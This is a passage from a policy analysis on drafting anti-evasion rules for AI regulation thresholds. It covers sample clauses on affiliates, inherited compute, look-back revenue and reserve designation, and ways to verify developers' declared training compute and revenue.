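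Texas has a 75 MW threshold for its rules on connecting large electricity users. A company that wanted 140 MW could try to avoid those rules by requesting two connections of 70 MW each. Both sites would still be far above the 20 MW threshold in NERC's first proposal, so a lower threshold elsewhere can reveal projects divided to avoid a higher one.

A register of these sites could help an AI regulator find large clusters. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts. A 20 MW site, the smallest in NERC's proposed range, could then run about 14,000 chips. At the speed and utilization used earlier, those chips would take roughly seven months to perform 10^26 operations, the American compute threshold for training a model.

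Electricity meters and cloud providers' records would not show whether a developer had divided one training project into two. The distance between data centers would not show it either, since a developer can send a half-trained model from Texas to Norway over the internet and continue training it there. FERC's other evidence of a divided project is easier to adapt, because two training projects can also share financing, engineers, contracts and a schedule.

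FERC can settle a dispute about a solar plant by inspecting the equipment and reading its output, once the law defines which output counts. A finished AI model contains much less evidence of how it was made, because its weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on.

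## Writing anti-evasion rules and checking who is covered

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million revenue line. A legislature can address most avoidance methods it foresees by adding a sentence or two to the law. Each addition also burdens honest companies, so drafters should start with the clauses that require the least judgment.

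The counting rules come first, because later clauses can't fix a vague measure. AI companies are unlikely to supply these rules. Khan found that OpenAI's proposals for federal law describe how it would override state law in far more detail than they describe measurement methods or threshold definitions. Clauses that a company can apply to itself from its own records come second. Clauses that depend on an official's judgment come last, to cover avoidance methods that nobody foresaw. After adding each clause, drafters can test the rule again on a list of hypothetical developers and drop the clause if it doesn't change any result they care about.

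### Sample clauses

In the samples below, "overseer" means whichever regulator or industry body applies the rule. The first clause deals with groups that divide a company or a training run:

> A developer and its affiliates count as one developer, and payments among them do not count as revenue. Training runs within that group count as one run if one continues or combines the results of another.

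Swap regulators already add affiliates' figures together this way. Under the clause, an honest corporate group has to collect figures from companies that have nothing to do with AI and track where its model weights go. The clause covers only companies linked by control, so it misses independent partners.

A look-back clause deals with companies that delay a contract or shrink for a few weeks, as some banks did each December:

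> On the first day of each month, a developer's revenue is the higher of its total for the past 12 months and its yearly average for the past 36 months.

The 12-month total covers companies that are growing fast, and the 36-month average keeps companies covered when their revenue dips briefly. The drawback is that the average also keeps covering companies whose business really has collapsed. If a developer earned $900 million a year for two years and then nothing, its average annual revenue would stay above $500 million for another 16 months. Training compute doesn't need averaging, because a model's total can't fall.

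A rebuttable presumption, which holds unless the company proves otherwise, deals with investors who control a laboratory without owning most of it:

> The law presumes that two companies are under common control if they share most of their directors, most of their technical staff or a dominant funder. Either company can rebut the presumption by proving that it decides independently which models to train and release.

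If a venture fund were the dominant funder of ten competing start-ups, each start-up would have to prove its independence. Drafters could spare them by exempting investors that have no say in training decisions. The rule's weakness is that a group can evade it by sharing slightly less than half of everything on the list.

The next clause concerns compute inherited from an earlier model, including one that a stranger trained:

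> A developer that adds at least 10^25 operations to an existing model counts as having used all the compute behind that model, including any compute used by others.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a narrower version. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The starting model had to be above the main threshold, so a model trained in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations would have escaped. The sample clause drops that condition. Its lower floor also covers fairly short reasoning training, which can greatly improve a model. Honest companies that build on open models would have to find out or estimate the original total, and the law would need a fallback figure for when they can't. The clause doesn't cover distillation, because a student model has new weights.

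A general anti-evasion clause is for methods that the drafters didn't think of:

> The overseer may disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a developer or model below a threshold. Training a smaller model or doing less business is not such an arrangement.

The second sentence protects companies that stay below the threshold by actually being smaller. Others are left unsure whether the rule applies to them, so a group that reorganizes for tax reasons may want a legal opinion first. The overseer also has to prove the company's purpose, which is often impossible.

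Reserve designation avoids that problem, because the overseer doesn't have to show that anybody evaded anything:

> The overseer may designate a developer below the thresholds if its models pose risks comparable to those posed by covered developers' models. It must first hear from the developer, then publish its reasons and review the decision every year.

Letting regulators designate models or companies that fall below the threshold is the best way to cover efficient and distilled models. The EU has such a power for AI models, and American regulators have one for large financial companies. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Moran, goes further and gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to designate the models and entities it covers. Small developers and their investors would struggle to predict designations. The power also does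 little if officials are reluctant to use it or lose in court, which is roughly what happened with the financial version.

The last clause concerns leaving:

> A covered developer stays covered until it has spent 24 consecutive months below the threshold.

Without an exit period, a developer that earned $520 million, $480 million, $510 million and $490 million in successive years would enter or leave California's large tier every January. The exit period matters mainly for revenue because, according to a compliance guide to California SB 53, a frontier developer keeps its duties for a model even if its later use of compute falls. The drawback is that a shrinking company must keep paying for audits when it can least afford them. A shorter exit period could be enough in a law that already averages revenue over 36 months.

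### Three companies and two linked runs

Suppose one holding company owns three AI companies, A, B and C, and each earns $300 million a year from outside customers. Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Company B takes the weights and trains the model with another 6 × 10^25, and C sells the result. The bare rule covers any company that has itself performed more than 10^26 operations on a model and earns more than $500 million a year. The table shows the effect of adding each tool to the bare rule separately, and then of adding two combinations of tools.

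| Rule | Highest compute counted | Revenue counted | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rule | 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | No |
| Plus affiliates' revenue only | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | No |
| Plus related runs only | 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | No |
| Plus the full aggregation clause | 1.2 × 10^26 | $900 million | Yes, the whole group |
| Plus the look-back clause | 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | No |
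| Plus the presumption of common control | 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | No |
| Plus inherited compute | 1.2 × 10^26, for B | $300 million | No |
| Plus inherited compute and affiliates' revenue | 1.2 × 10^26, for B | $900 million | Yes, but only B |
| Plus the general clause | 1.2 × 10^26 | $900 million | Only if the overseer proves the purpose |
| Plus reserve designation | Not needed | Not needed | Only if the overseer finds comparable risk |
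| Plus the exit clause | 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | No, unless the law covered the group before it split |

The rule covers only companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, and each company on its own is below both. A clause therefore has to correct both figures to bring any of them under the rule, as the aggregation clause does. Counting inherited compute works nearly as well if the law also adds up affiliates' revenue, but it leaves A uncovered, even though A did half the training.

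The presumption has no effect here because nobody disputes who owns the three companies, and the bare rule would not count them together anyway. It would matter in a law with an aggregation clause if the owners replaced the holding company with three separate funds that appointed the same directors. Without the presumption, the aggregation clause would then no longer cover the group.

A drafter who copied California's definitions would probably miss this group, because those definitions depend on how much compute the developer itself has used. The words "counts as having used" in the sample clause on inherited compute would cover the group. Unlike New York's wording on people who act in concert, the clause would not require proof of an agreement.

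If each of the three companies earned $160 million instead, the group's total would be $480 million. No way of counting would bring it above $500 million, so only designation could cover the group.

### Purpose tests and effect tests

The general clause is a purpose test, which depends on why a company made an arrangement, while the aggregation clause is an effect test, which depends only on what the arrangement did.

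Purpose is hard to prove. Company B could say that it had idle chips and A did not, and a company with good lawyers won't discuss the threshold in internal messages. The overseer would then have to argue from timing, or from signs that the arrangement made the training slower or more expensive. Even if a group admitted that avoidance was one of its reasons, it could claim that tax was the larger one, and so that avoidance was not the "main purpose". "One of the main purposes" would be easier to prove but would risk catching more reorganizations done for ordinary business reasons.

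An effect test avoids these problems but also covers companies that aren't trying to evade the rules. Under the clause on inherited compute, a start-up that downloads an open model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of its own exceeds the compute threshold, although it performed less than a tenth of the total. A revenue test might still exempt it from the heavier duties.

The choice of test should depend on the consequences for the company. If it only has to file reports from now on, a mistake costs an innocent company a moderate amount, and an effect test is acceptable. To fine a company for past concealment, the overseer should have to prove that the company knew it was above the threshold. The law can also start from the effect and let the company rebut it, for example by treating two linked runs as one unless the developers show that they decided on them separately. This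 puts the burden of proof on the people who hold the documents, though it favors companies that keep good records.

### Who declares coverage, and when

These clauses work only if somebody finds out that a developer has crossed the threshold, and every existing law leaves that mainly to the developer. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, and it can learn this before training starts.

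The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give a developer 90 days from the day it first qualifies as large to file a disclosure statement, once the bill's first year had passed, and would require it to renew the statement every year. Frontier developers below the large tier would not have to file. New York's rule takes effect in January 2027 and has no such grace period in its text. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A company whose revenue passed $500 million in December would apparently need one on January 1, before it had closed its books for the year.

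Neither statement has to include the figures that decide coverage. The House bill requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not training compute, revenue or spending. New York's list is similar, although its office may demand more information. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the House bill, describes Safe Superintelligence as a laboratory worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website, and predicts that people will learn what it has been doing. That seems optimistic, because the company would have to register only if its revenue exceeded $50 million over 36 months, and even then its statement would reveal little about its research.

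California doesn't require companies to declare that they are covered. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. They describe a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify the claims. But ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

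ARI's criticism fits the statute better on coverage. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) mentions outside checks on coverage only in its yearly review of the definitions. The law does not provide for a public list of covered developers. It also does not expressly grant the power to demand training records from a company that says it is below the threshold, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general investigative powers.

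### Records that can confirm a declaration

A company's own total is hard to check in isolation but easier to check against records that other people made for other reasons:

| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | The most computation a customer could have done on rented chips | What the chips were doing |
| Chip inventories and purchase records | The same for chips the company owns | Use of rented chips |
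| Training logs | Parameters, tokens, running time and the weights a run started from | Runs whose logs the company withholds |
| Audited accounts | Revenue, affiliates and total spending | Which model the money paid for |

Suppose a developer declares that its largest model took 8.5 × 10^25 operations. Its invoices show 20,000 chips for 180 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, those chips would have performed about 1.24 × 10^26 operations. The overseer can then ask how the developer used the other 3.9 × 10^25. Serving customers or unrelated experiments might explain all of it, which the overseer can check against the logs for those jobs. If the developer can't produce the logs, its declaration is doubtful.

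Financial accounts provide a separate check because cost and compute don't always move together. Casper and colleagues point out that training data written by people can be very expensive but takes no computation, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer can lower one figure by switching between the two kinds of data, but this usually raises the other. They also suggest that regulators publish templates, estimation methods and acceptable margins of error, which would spare honest developers some guesswork.

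Suppliers could report directly to the overseer. A bill in an earlier U.S. Congress would have put frontier models, certain chips and rented computing services under a single AI safety review office, so the same staff could have compared a developer's declaration with its suppliers' records. The House bill gives its new Under Secretary no express power to demand records from a developer that hasn't registered. The auditors it requires would have wide access, but their job would be to check whether a large developer follows its safety framework. A company that claims to be below the large tier would have no such auditor.

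Staffing may also be a problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists reviewing the thresholds as one of many duties for an office that the bill does little to set up. The bill's fees would pay only for running the registration system.

### Employees who know the numbers

The engineers who scheduled the training and the accountants who paid for it are the people most likely to know that a declared total is false. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out most of these engineers and accountants. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that a report discloses a violation, and SB 53 preserves that right.

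SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. A company that wrongly claims not to be large presumably won't have set one up. The House bill has no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but crossing a threshold doesn't count as a safety incident.

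ARI proposes letting the government examine a covered developer "for cause" after a protected whistleblower's report. Drafters should extend this power to companies that claim to be below the threshold, and protect anyone who knows how a company calculated its figures, including contractors. They should also protect an employee who had good grounds for a report but turns out to be wrong, because the correct total may depend on a disputed rule about synthetic data or abandoned runs.

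### What a false declaration costs

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day also applies to false information that a company fails to correct. A company that stayed silent for a year would owe $365,000, or $3.65 million at the House bill's daily rate.

Whether that deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose concealment saves a developer $20 million a year in audits and other duties, and the chance of being caught is one in four. The penalty would have to exceed $80 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. Both laws have larger general penalties that might also apply. The House bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking any rule in the section that contains the registration duty. A developer would argue that the smaller, more specific penalty replaces this one, but the drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence. New York's specific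 penalty expressly applies in addition to any other, but the larger penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

California prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, its management and, for large developers, compliance with their safety frameworks. The prohibition doesn't mention statements about a developer's size, so a company that publicly understated its training compute might not violate it.

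A penalty this large needs protection for honest mistakes, since two careful people can reach different totals from the same records. The law could let a developer correct an error within 30 days without a fine if it had kept its calculations and followed the published method, and reserve the heaviest penalties for knowingly false figures. It could also require a senior officer to sign the calculation, which would make it easier to prove that the developer knew a figure was false.

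### Registration below the threshold

A system that collects filings only from developers who admit that the law covers them has a serious gap, because a company can file nothing without making a false statement. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring a short annual filing from developers well below the main threshold, perhaps starting at a tenth of it.

For the American laws, a tenth would be 10^25 operations. The filing duty should depend on compute alone, because a revenue condition would again miss laboratories with no product. Each developer would report:

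- its largest training total, with the calculation;
- any earlier model it started from;
- its affiliates;
- its revenue and AI spending for the year.

In the worked example, A and B would both have to file. B's filing would name A's model as its starting point, so the overseer would see the link between the two runs without an investigation. The overseer would also know which developers to watch as they approached the main threshold.

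Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a broader registry that she proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, tests, known capabilities and risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. They would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent filings. The three proposers set the initial threshold just above the largest model then available because they wanted to give the government information it didn't yet have.

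Hadfield would also penalize commercial buyers that failed to check a model's registration, much as employers must check that a worker may legally work. This would give developers a commercial reason to register. Buyers' checks work less well when there is a threshold, because a buyer can't tell whether an unregistered model is below the threshold or its developer has broken the law. The overseer would have to issue some kind of certificate to developers that are exempt, too. The checks also wouldn't help with a model that its developer doesn't release.

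The burden on start-ups should be small if the filing stays short. Suppose it takes $40,000 of staff and lawyers' time. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $8 million at the price used earlier, so the filing would add half a percent. It would also give developers little reason to stay below the new line. If each additional 10^25 operations brings a developer a net gain of $4 million, as assumed earlier, stopping at the line would save money only for a developer that had planned to exceed it by less than 1%.

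Start-ups could still object that the duties will grow once the government has a list of companies. They might also fear leaks to competitors or a ruinous fine for a paperwork mistake. The statute can keep filings confidential, cap fines for small companies and require new legislation to add duties. More companies will have to register as computing gets cheaper, so the overseer should also be able to raise the registration threshold.
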